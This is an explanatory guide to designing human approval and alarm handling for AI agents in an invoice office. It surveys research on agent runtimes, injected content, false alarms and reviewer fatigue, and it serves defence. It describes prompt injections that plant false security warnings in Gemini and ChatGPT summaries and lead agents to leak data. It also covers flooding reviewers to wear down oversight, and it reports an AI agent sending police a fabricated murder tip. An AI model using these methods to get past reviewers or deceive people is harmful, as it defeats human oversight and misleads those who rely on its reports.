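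If 198 of the invoice office's 200 requests in a day were honest, a model that refused 16% of the honest ones would stop about 32, while one that refused 2% would stop about four. Both rates should be lower for ordinary requests, because those in the test were deliberately suspicious. The office can measure its own rate by running a model on past requests before letting it stop any new ones.

A model could screen requests for the controller, but its approval shouldn't replace the controller's. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues judged the strongest of the outside designs they tested, doesn't count a model's output as human approval.

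Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions, and including it did not make their decisions worse. People may behave more like the simulated approver that trusted the explanation, especially since HAT-Lab's participants so often believed a compromised agent. These approval-card experiments had no human subjects, so they can't show whether people would. Until someone tests this, the office could leave the explanation off approval cards or hide it behind a button. That would not suit alarms, because the agent's own words may be the only description of the danger.

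### What ready-made agent software does

Many developers use a ready-made runtime with its own way of pausing for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these. They ran tests on nine and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no approval mechanism. The tests of effect binding covered eight approval mechanisms:

| Runtime | What happens if someone changes the action after approval |
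|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The runtime rejects the changed action |
| AutoGen (approval of code) | The runtime executes exactly the code that the person approved |
| MCP Python SDK | The server keeps the details, so the change has no effect |
| Google ADK | The runtime rejects changes made through its normal interface, but not changes to its stored sessions |
| LangGraph and Agno | The runtime executes whatever details the saved task contains when it resumes |
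| Pydantic AI | The runtime executes the details in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI (approval before a tool call) | A later piece of code can change what an earlier one approved, a gap the researchers rate as minor |

Three of the eight passed, one passed in part and four failed. Another researcher had already reported Agno's problem in versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested. All these products change quickly, so a designer should repeat the test on the version they intend to use by approving a harmless action, altering it before the agent resumes, and checking whether the software carries out the approved action or the altered one.

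The runtimes also did not reliably limit each approval to a single use. In five of them, restoring an earlier saved state and resuming from it made the software carry out an approved action twice. The approvals had no serial number or expiry date, so the restored software had no record that they had already been used.

A design can pass the binding test and still mislead the approver. The MCP kit passed, but its forms display whatever text the server supplies. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, but a developer could easily overlook this. Most of the successful attacks on the outside designs broke trusted rendering.

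None of the ten runtimes appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify. This finding comes from reading the software's interfaces, not from testing. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned entries, which anyone with write access to the storage can create. If the office and its bank later disagreed about who authorised a payment, such an entry would prove very little.

*Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on approvals in automated workflows, notes that when a separate system handles the approval, the workflow's log may record the outcome but not the evidence the human reviewed. An entry reading "approved, 14:32" doesn't show whether the controller knew the account was new.

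With Agent Step-Up, anyone who has the controller's public key can confirm that the controller's passkey signed a particular action. The signature doesn't cover the agent's explanation or prove that the controller saw the right card, since the page could have displayed a different one. The office should therefore store the complete card, including any warnings, with each signature. If it also added a digest of the card to the challenge, an investigator could tell whether someone had altered the stored card since the approval.

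### Whether the approver needs a second device

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the gateway's card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. It did as well as the full design in every AgentDojo replay and in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The three exceptions came from the permission for similar actions, which only the full design offered, so the phone itself had no measurable benefit in these tests.

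This finding is compatible with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues that no approval protocol is secure without a trusted device or something equivalent, because the two papers assume different things about the agent's host. In the proof, the agent can control the whole machine, including the screen and keyboard. In the experiments, the agent could lie and change its requests, but it never took over the display, which is the danger a second device protects against. A card on the same machine was therefore as trustworthy as one on a phone.

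Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, make the same assumption as the experiments. Their system protects people who let an agent operate a web browser. It builds a card from the pending action, displays the card in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't alter it, and checks the action again just before carrying it out. Across 24 scenarios and several models, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card and never with it. A program simulated the user, and the researchers assumed the attacker couldn't compromise the operating system.

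A designer can decide whether the approver needs a separate device by considering whether an agent could gain control of the machine on which the approver reads the card. In the invoice office, the approval dialog runs on the same server as the agents, so an agent could gain control of it, and the controller needs a separate device. A person whose browser agent can click on web pages but can't run programs has less reason to carry one. A separate device is also useful when the approver may later have to prove to someone else what they approved.

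Agent Step-Up assumes that the phone has not been compromised and requires no evidence of this. The Countersign app collects such evidence, but Breckenridge and colleagues do not specify how requests should be worded or laid out. An office could combine the two by having Countersign display the gateway's card and sign the digest of the stored payment.

### When an accurate card is not enough

A person can still approve a harmful action if the card describes it correctly but omits the fact that makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the invoice office. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Injected content leads the agent to copy the full invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The card shows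 the correct recipient and file name, and the user has allowed the agent to email the auditor. Only the file's history shows that the action breaks the user's instructions.

The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
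|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The exact details alone helped much less than the results from simulated approvers and language models might suggest. With only 20 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the first two rows. The comparison also isn't quite fair to trusted rendering, because two-thirds of the harmful requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps. People who saw the most helpful version approved less than half as many harmful requests as those who saw the short description, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Most of that gain came from adding information.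 Arranging it better may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure.

The last version put the user's original instruction at the top and stated the combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice lines and would go to the auditor. Producing that sentence requires a program outside the agent's control to track which files were used to create others. The office's gateway already keeps a similar record of what each subagent has read, and could extend it to the files subagents create.

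The same record lets the gateway block some actions without asking anyone. A separate test with two small language models used a program to check each action's history against the user's instructions. The program reduced the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. If the office can state a rule exactly, such as that invoice lines never leave the firm, the gateway should enforce it so that the controller doesn't have to decide.

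Other decisions will still need a person, and people make mistakes even when the request shows the problem. Some of the harmful requests in the study could be recognised from the action alone, for example because it named a prohibited recipient. Volunteers with the most helpful version still approved 7 of 40 such requests. They also had no experience of the controller's working day, in which nearly every request is honest and 200 decisions at 33 seconds each would take 110 minutes. Some facts are also not in any record the gateway can check. The card can show a new account number correctly, but the controller still has to phone the supplier to find out whose account it is.

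## Handling an alarm that may be false

When a subagent requests approval for an action, the gateway can show the controller that action and void the approval if anyone changes it. It can't do this for an alarm, which is a claim of fact. If subagent 14 reports that criminals have taken over a supplier's email account, the gateway has no stored payment from which to build a card. The signature proves only that subagent 14 wrote the report, and nothing in the office's systems records whether the claim is true.

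Alarms also lack the safe default that approval requests have. If the controller ignores an approval request, the payment stays blocked and the office loses some time. If they ignore a true alarm, the fraud goes ahead, and if they act on a false one, an honest supplier may go unpaid.

In October 2026, police in Philadelphia learned that an Anthropic AI agent had sent them a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). The agent had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A designer writing such a list can easily overlook messages, because they do harm through the people who believe them.

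### Mistakes, planted alarms and flooding

A subagent may simply be mistaken, often because it lacks context that a clerk would have. These mistakes are usually scattered across suppliers and subagents, and the office can reduce them by giving subagents better information.

When injected content causes an alarm, an attacker has designed that alarm. The attacker usually wants the controller to do something, such as freeze a competitor's payments or call a particular telephone number, so the alarm tends to recommend that action. Giving the subagent better information won't help much. The office should isolate the document and look at everything else the same sender has submitted.

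An attacker may also want the controller to do nothing. They can trigger repeated false alarms about changed bank details, wait until the controller stops investigating them, and then send the forged letter that matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on reviewer fatigue, lists flooding among the established attacks on human reviewers. Muting alarms about bank details in response would help the attacker.

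The office can rarely tell from a single message which of these has happened, but it may be able to tell from several together. If the gateway's provenance records show that eight alarms in one morning all trace back to documents from one new sender, chance is an unlikely explanation. The office should note the cause of each false alarm once it is known, because an attack needs investigating, while a mistake means the subagent needs better information.

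### Planted warnings in AI summaries

Security researchers have shown that planted text can make widely used assistants display false alarms. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration against Google's Gemini, which can summarise emails for people who use Gmail at work. The email contained an instruction that the recipient could not see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that appeared to come from Google, saying that someone had compromised their password and giving a number to call.

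Google said that nobody had used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. A month before Figueroa's post, Google (2025) had described several defences, one of which replaces suspicious web addresses in a summary with "suspicious link removed". That defence wouldn't stop the warning in the demonstration, which used a telephone number instead of a link.

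*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes a similar result with ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to summarise a web page containing planted text. It produced a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. In another version, the notice contained a QR code for the user to scan with a phone, which would have bypassed any protection on their office computer.

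Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the result from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was marked as a duplicate of an issue already reported.

Neither demonstration measured how many people would have called the number or clicked the link. But in both, the false warning appeared in the assistant's own window and style, and nothing marked it as text from a stranger. Figueroa recommends teaching users that a summary is never an authoritative security alert.

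The invoice office can make that rule easy to follow by having the gateway send every alarm to the controller's registered phone, on a screen that no agent can write to directly. A "security alert" in the daily summary is then not an alarm, and the controller should report it as a probable injection and ignore its advice.

### How few alarms are true

Suppose the office reads 2,000 documents a day and one in 10,000 reveals a real incident, or about one a week. If its subagents raise an alarm for 95% of these documents and 0.5% of the harmless ones, they send an average of 0.19 true alarms a day ($2{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.95$) and about 10 false ones ($2{,}000 \times 0.9999 \times 0.005$). Only 1.9% of the alarms are true, even though the subagents judge more than 99% of documents correctly.

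Even if the subagent caught every real incident, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 3.7%, because almost all the alarms come from the huge number of harmless documents. Failing to account for how many documents are harmless is called the base-rate fallacy.

An independent check does much more. Suppose it passes 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. In terms of odds,

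$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm, passed})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{alarm, passed})}=\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times\frac{0.95}{0.005}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx 0.34$$

which means that about 25% of the alarms that pass the check are true. The last fraction multiplies the odds by 18, but only if the check's errors are independent of the subagent's.

If an attacker plants forty more alarms a day, the figures change as follows:

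| Situation | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are true | Controller's time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.19 | 10 | 1.9% | 30 minutes |
| Independent check | 0.17 | 0.5 | 25% | 2 minutes |
| Forty planted alarms, no check | 0.19 | 50 | 0.4% | 150 minutes |
| Forty planted alarms, independent check | 0.17 | 2.5 | 6% | 8 minutes |

A controller with 60 minutes a day and 150 minutes of unchecked alarms could look into only two in five of them, even if they neglected every approval request. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the check stops planted alarms as often as honest mistakes. An attacker who knows what the check looks for may be able to get more planted alarms through.

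The check also wrongly discards about five real alarms a year. The office receives about 50 documents a year that reveal real incidents, assuming 250 working days, and the subagents raise no alarm for two or three of them. The gateway should keep the discarded alarms so that someone can review a sample.

An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true may still be worth three minutes of the controller's time. Without the check, the controller would spend about two hours and 40 minutes on alarms for each real incident they found, which is worthwhile if the incident is an £18,400 fraud. But few people keep looking carefully at alarms when 98% of them are false.

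### How people respond to frequent false alarms

False alarms are a long-standing problem for security teams and hospitals. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. In hospitals, studies have found that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and staff responded measurably more slowly to real emergencies as a result, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

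Conklin and colleagues point out that someone who has seen mostly false alarms is rational to conclude that the display is noise. That conclusion is right nearly every time, but it is disastrous when an alarm is real. Telling the controller to take every alarm seriously is therefore unlikely to work for long.

True alarms can be far rarer than in the invoice office. At one large site, only about 0.01% of daily security alerts were connected to a real attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). At that rate, an office with ten alarms each working day would get a true one about once every four years. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting alerts with language models, gives the data breach at the American retailer Target as an example of what can follow. Target's security vendor had sent alerts, but they were missed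 among the many irrelevant ones.

The office can limit the damage by not relying on alarms for its most important protections. It already blocks every payment to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier, so an attacker who has taught the controller to ignore alarms about bank details still can't get the money without getting past that call.

### A form for alarms, and a link to the evidence

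The office can handle every alarm in the same order. The subagent fills in a form, the gateway puts a temporary hold on whatever is at risk, something independent checks the claim, and the controller decides.

The form should cover what the subagent saw, where it saw it, what is at stake and by when someone must act. The gateway fills in as much as it can from the office's own systems:

| Field | What the subagent writes | What the gateway adds |
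|---|---|---|
| What was seen | The letter gives a new bank account, and its reply address is unfamiliar | The account and address in the office's records |
| Where | Document 1,342, page 1 | The sender, the time of arrival and a link to the stored original |
| What is at stake | The next payment to this supplier | £18,400, from the payment system |
| By when | Before the payment leaves | 16:00 today, from the payment schedule |

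With this form, the controller will notice a false deadline in a planted alarm, because they can see both that the subagent wrote "within ten minutes" and that the payment leaves in six hours. The gateway should accept a form with blanks, since a subagent may notice something wrong without knowing what is at stake. As on an approval request, the form has a small box for the subagent's own words, but the gateway should remove any telephone number or link from it.

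The link should open the original document outside the agent's reach, on the controller's device, in a viewer that can't follow links or run anything in the file. The viewer should show the document as a person would see it, beside the exact text the subagent received. In the Gemini demonstration, a recipient who opened the original email would have found nothing wrong with it, but comparing the two versions would have revealed the planted instruction.

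The subagent should also cite the document and page for each observation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other work, found that labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced the models' false-alarm rate by up to 32 percentage points. The labels added almost no overhead.

### A check that has not read the suspect text

A second subagent that reads the same letter is a poor check, because planted text that misled the first may mislead the second in the same way. The check would then pass nearly every planted alarm. The final fraction in the odds formula would fall from 18 to about 1, so the second opinion would barely change the odds.

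A better check uses information that the letter's author couldn't have written. An ordinary program can look up whether the account number has appeared in other suppliers' letters, whether the supplier has used the sender's address before, and whether any colleague has already recorded a call about the change. If the answers don't settle the matter, a person phones the supplier on the number in the office's records. The program should run first because a call takes about three minutes.

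Some alarms concern things that no database covers, such as a letter that seems to threaten an employee. The controller could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the alarm to read the letter and describe what it contains. This check is weaker than consulting an outside source, because the colleague and the subagent rely on the same letter, but the colleague won't have the subagent's interpretation in mind.

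*Beyond Accuracy* gives the office a reason to be cautious about using a language model as the checker and showing it the subagent's full reasoning. Overseers in the paper wrongly rejected 39% of correct work when they saw no record of the steps behind it, and 60% when they saw a detailed one. The detailed record reduced the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero. Counting both kinds of mistake, it was worth having only if a missed error was at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

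The study examined completed work, not alarms about suppliers, so its rates may not carry over. If they did, 4.6% of the alarms that passed the check would be true without the detailed record and 3.1% with it, far below the 25% in the example. A missed fraud could easily do more harm than fifteen false alarms, but an overloaded controller may miss the fraud even when an alarm reports it. The study also found that excessive suspicion came mostly from particular models, so an office should test a model on harmless documents before using it as a checker.

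### Holding a payment during the check

A hold is a temporary stop that the controller can lift. It gives the office time for the check, and it is almost always worthwhile when pausing does little harm. If a payment is due to leave at 16:00 and an alarm arrives at 10:00, holding the payment until noon does not delay it.

When a hold does cost something, the office should compare the possible losses. If $p$ is the probability that the alarm is true, $L$ the loss that a hold would prevent, and $c$ the cost of holding an honest payment, then holding is worthwhile when

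$$p\,L > (1-p)\,c$$

When $p$ is 1.9%, holding an £18,400 payment because of an unchecked alarm is worthwhile if the hold would cost less than about £350. The limit rises to about £6,300 if the alarm has passed the independent check, and falls to about £70 for an unchecked alarm during the flood of forty planted alarms. An office that would lose £5,000 if a supplier stopped deliveries should therefore check an alarm before freezing that supplier's payments.

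The formula assumes that the cost of a hold is random, but an attacker can choose when and where to cause one. They might plant an alarm at 15:50, when even a short hold makes the payment miss that day's run, or target the one supplier whose parts the factory needs tomorrow. If alarms trigger holds automatically, anyone who can get a document into the office can stop its payments.

A narrow hold limits what an attacker can gain by planting a false alarm. Suppose the alarm is that criminals have taken over a supplier's email account. The controller only needs to block changes to the supplier's details. Payments can continue, because money sent to the bank account the office has used for years would still reach the supplier. If the alarm was planted, it would delay a paperwork change without affecting deliveries.

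The gateway can apply such a narrow hold automatically and leave anything wider to the controller. Each hold should have an expiry time, and the office should decide in advance what happens when it expires. A payment to an account with a long history can go ahead, while a payment to a new account stays blocked until someone has made the call. If payments to new accounts were also released, an attacker could flood the controller and wait for the holds to lapse.

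Pausing some systems even briefly, such as a hospital's computers or a factory's cooling system, can do immediate damage that restarting them doesn't repair. An alarm about such a system has to be checked before the system is paused. The check must be fast, so a person should be on duty to make it.

### What happened when police required verification

Burglar alarms, which have a similar base-rate problem, provide data on checking an alarm before acting on it. In Dallas in 2004, only 2.8% of 62,000 alarm calls were valid, according to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

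On 1 December 2000, Salt Lake City began requiring an eyewitness before sending police to a burglar alarm. The witness was usually a private guard, who went to the building and called the police if there were signs of a break-in. This check was independent of the alarm's sensor because the guard looked at the building itself.

Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports that police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001. The department estimated that this freed 8,482 hours of officers' time in the first year. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that the police took an average of 40 minutes to arrive before the change, while guards from private companies took 6 to 15 minutes. Adding a step made the response faster only because the police had given these calls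 such low priority. An office whose controller already answers within ten minutes shouldn't expect the same gain in speed.

Police also reached other urgent calls sooner, though the sources disagree about how much. The department puts the improvement at nearly a minute, an early report published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001) at two minutes, and Blackstone and colleagues at more than six minutes between 2000 and 2002.

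Critics feared that the rule would encourage burglars. The city recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000, 2,209 in 2001 and 2,512 in 2002, and the number later fell. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted combination of similar cities that had no such rule, and estimated that it had 26% fewer burglaries than it would have had without the rule. They did not claim that the rule was the cause, because they had so little data. The figures show no clear harm, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker than the estimate suggests.

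About 99% of the alarms that reached the police were false both before and after the rule took effect. The city had exempted panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a person sets off by hand, because someone facing a robber can't wait for a guard. Most of the remaining police responses were to these alarms, nearly all of which were false.

An invoice office needs a similar exemption for urgent alarms, but an attacker would describe every planted alarm as urgent. So the gateway should base the exemption on facts it can verify, such as a payment scheduled to go out in the next ten minutes.

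The number of valid alarms in the police records also fell, from 64 to 5. Guards presumably reported some of the missing ones as burglaries in progress, but the published figures don't show how many, or how many burglars left before a guard arrived. An office that adds a check should record what happens to every alarm the check rejects, to avoid the same gap in its records.

Results elsewhere depended on how firmly a city applied the rule. False alarms reported to police fell by 97% over two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, where the police rarely imposed fines and let officers respond when they had time. A controller who still looks into unchecked alarms on quiet days would likewise lose much of the benefit.

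The burglar-alarm figures mostly concern accidents. In one British study that Blackstone and colleagues cite, insects set off 30% of alarms and pets another 10%. The precedent is good evidence that an independent check can handle a large volume of accidental alarms, but it gives little evidence of how well a check would work against an attacker who studies it and plants alarms designed to pass.

### Preparing a retraction in advance

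When an alarm turns out to be false, someone has to tell everyone who acted on it, and this can take a long time. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill, and was slow to correct the warning. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reconstructs the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

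At 8:05 a supervisor played a recording to three warning officers. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but by mistake it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". Two officers understood that it was an exercise. The third reported hearing only "this is not a drill", and at 8:07 sent a real alert. The software's confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", had the same wording for real alerts as for tests.

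By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled it, which stopped equipment from sending it again but did not send an "all clear" or remove the warning from anyone's phone. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss how to send a correction through the alert system, an official started writing it at 8:31, and the agency sent it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency spent most of that time on decisions and wording it could have settled months earlier.

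In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the drill's checklist contained no procedure for correcting a false alert. She recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the alert, since many people who saw the warning on their phones would not have followed Hawaii's emergency management agency on social media. The agency has since prepared a template for corrections. It also added a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

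The agency now requires two people to approve every alert. This would probably have prevented the mistake, because the other officers had understood the recording. But all three officers relied on the same recording, and if it had left out the word "exercise", they might all have believed it. A call to US Pacific Command, which already knew that nobody had launched a missile, would have been a more independent check. The call would have had to be quick, because the state expected to have only 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public of a real attack.

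A slow correction also affects later alarms. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told a House subcommittee that Hawaii's false missile alert had damaged the credibility of alert messages, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. The FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

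In the invoice office, the gateway can keep a list of everyone who received an alarm and every hold it caused. If the alarm proves false, the controller chooses "retract" on their registered phone. The gateway then lifts the holds and sends a prepared message over the same routes, for example: "The 10:40 alarm about this supplier was false. Payments have resumed, and you can place orders as usual." The message should include the cause once someone knows it, because colleagues who learn that a forged letter triggered the alarm have less reason to distrust the next one.

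The office should also prepare for alarms that reach people outside it. If a buyer has already told the supplier that its payments are frozen, the buyer has to call the supplier back, and the gateway can only remind the buyer to do so. In the live test of chat agents, an impostor got an agent to send a false emergency message to its contacts. A correction from the same agent would have been hard to believe, so the correction has to come from a person whom the recipients can identify.

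A forged retraction could call off a true alarm, so the gateway should accept retractions only from the controller's registered device. A subagent that reverses its assessment can send new evidence but can't lift the hold, because planted text might have caused the reversal.

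## Limiting the number and cost of messages

Every protection described so far uses some of the same hour, in which the controller reads the gateway's cards, looks into alarms and phones suppliers about new accounts. An attacker can use up that hour too. Emailing a suspicious-looking invoice takes a criminal almost no effort, but the controller spends three minutes on the alarm it causes. The office therefore has to budget the controller's attention and decide how much of it each agent may use.

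### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue is partly tiredness and partly a habit that rest doesn't cure. If 198 of a day's 200 requests are legitimate, a controller who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time and finishes early. They notice the saved time every day, but a mistake may go undiscovered for months.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what their agents may do, identifies the pressure to keep work moving as another reason people approve requests. It warns that repeated approval may not reflect growing trust, so a product that widens an agent's permissions after a run of approvals may be doing so because its user stopped checking requests carefully.

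Small surveys and incident reports suggest that users commonly approve agents' requests without checking them carefully. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Such reports record only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

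People who get fewer prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully. In Yan's simulated day, a separate group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it had to decide on, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is imperfect, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, and 18 decisions may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people use the time they save to read more closely.

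### When more oversight lets more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, models what happens over a longer run of requests. A program called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score, then either allows the action or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

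$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\times\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the request's place in the queue and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it without asking or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more requests to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. The paper ran 125 programming actions through the model, two-thirds of them dangerous:

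| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when subagents escalate some actions but not all, because each harmless request moves later ones back a place in the queue. Once the queue exceeds the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer will stop a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each place the request moves back.

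This gain depends entirely on which requests the guard drops. Under the formula, even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, but no chance of stopping one they never see. A guard that dropped requests at random would therefore let more danger through than one that escalated everything. There is also no agreed standard for which actions are safe, so an office has to write down its own. When a language model labelled the 125 actions in three different roles, it called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 as a cautious one.

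The fatigue curve was assumed rather than fitted to data from real reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that the peak follows directly from it. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, which is unrealistic, and the test actions were deliberately difficult. The 42% and 57% figures are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show how adding approval steps could make a system less safe.

### What happens in a flood

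An attacker can exploit the same curve by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the paper's simulation with a capacity of 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated only 26%, the reviewer did not begin to tire until about 100 harmless actions. By 250, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against either guard, so escalating less often delays the attack's success but does not prevent it.

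Kodathala and colleagues simulated a different flood, in which the agent made up to 30 malicious requests in one session. Their simulated approver read the main fields of each card but sometimes missed a wrong detail. To limit requests, the gateway allowed one open card per session and six calls a minute, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attacker got at least one approval 45% to 60% of the time with these limits, compared with every time without them.

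Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If each request has a 20% chance of deceiving the approver, at least one of 30 attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time ($1-0.8^{30}$), and at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time ($1-0.8^{3}$). The limits reduce the number of attempts but not each attempt's chance of success. If a clearer card halved that chance to 10%, at least one of three attempts would succeed 27% of the time.

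The researchers also varied how often the gateway asked for approval, assuming that fatigue from each prompt made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions the gateway allowed without a prompt. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the small gap between 31% and 35% is no reason to prefer asking selectively over asking about everything.

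A designer can't count on ready-made software to limit floods of requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent runtimes for such a limit, and none capped the number of requests within a run. In five of them, the model could open 20 approval requests in a single turn. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let an agent open 50 and leaves limits to the software around it. The office therefore has to build limits into its own gateway.

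### Limits and their side effects

A cap on each subagent's requests stops one compromised subagent from taking up the controller's whole day. An attacker can get around this cap by misleading several subagents, since twenty subagents with ten requests each can still send 200. The gateway can also use its provenance records to cap the requests that trace back to any one sender. The per-subagent cap will also limit an honest subagent that gets a difficult batch of invoices, so the gateway should queue excess requests instead of discarding them, and tell the controller once that the subagent has reached its limit.

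The controller needs a cap too. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

If a cap on the controller's load were the only limit, an attacker could use up the day's quota early and shut out every legitimate request after that. The gateway can prevent this by taking requests from the subagents in rotation. Suppose subagent 14 sends 80 requests at once and the controller spends 18 seconds on each. If the gateway delivered requests in order of arrival, the next subagent's request would wait 24 minutes. With rotation, it would wait behind at most one request from each of the other 19 subagents, which would take less than six minutes.

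Merging duplicates keeps a repeated request from taking up the controller's time twice. The gateway should merge approval requests only if they have the same digest, because an attacker could otherwise slip a different account number into a group of similar payments. The digest should cover the invoice number, so that two real invoices for the same amount stay separate. The gateway can merge alarms more loosely, for example whenever they concern the same supplier, as long as the controller can open each original. An attacker can defeat exact merging by changing the amount in each request by a penny, so the gateway has to enforce the caps as well.

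A lockout after several refusals limits how many times an agent can request approval. But some refusals have innocent causes, such as a missing delivery note, and an attacker could provoke enough refusals to silence a subagent that was about to read a forged letter. The lockout should therefore stop approval requests but not alarms. It should also block the refused payment, whichever agent requests it, because agents look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

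Batching collects similar low-risk requests for the controller to review together, perhaps at 11:00 and 15:00. This reduces interruptions, and an unusual amount may stand out in a list of ordinary ones. But one tap can then release twenty payments, and an attacker needs only one fraudulent payment to go unnoticed. The gateway should keep payments to new accounts out of batches, show the amount and account for each item, and let the controller remove one without rejecting the rest. Batching also delays requests, but this does no harm if the payments aren't sent until 16:00.

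### An allowance that a flood can't use up

Any of these limits could hold back a true alarm, so the controller needs time set aside for alarms. The gateway already exempts emergencies it can verify, but some urgent warnings, such as one about a threatening letter, won't fit any rule. For these, the office could give every subagent one emergency alarm that reaches the controller at once, even if other messages are waiting.

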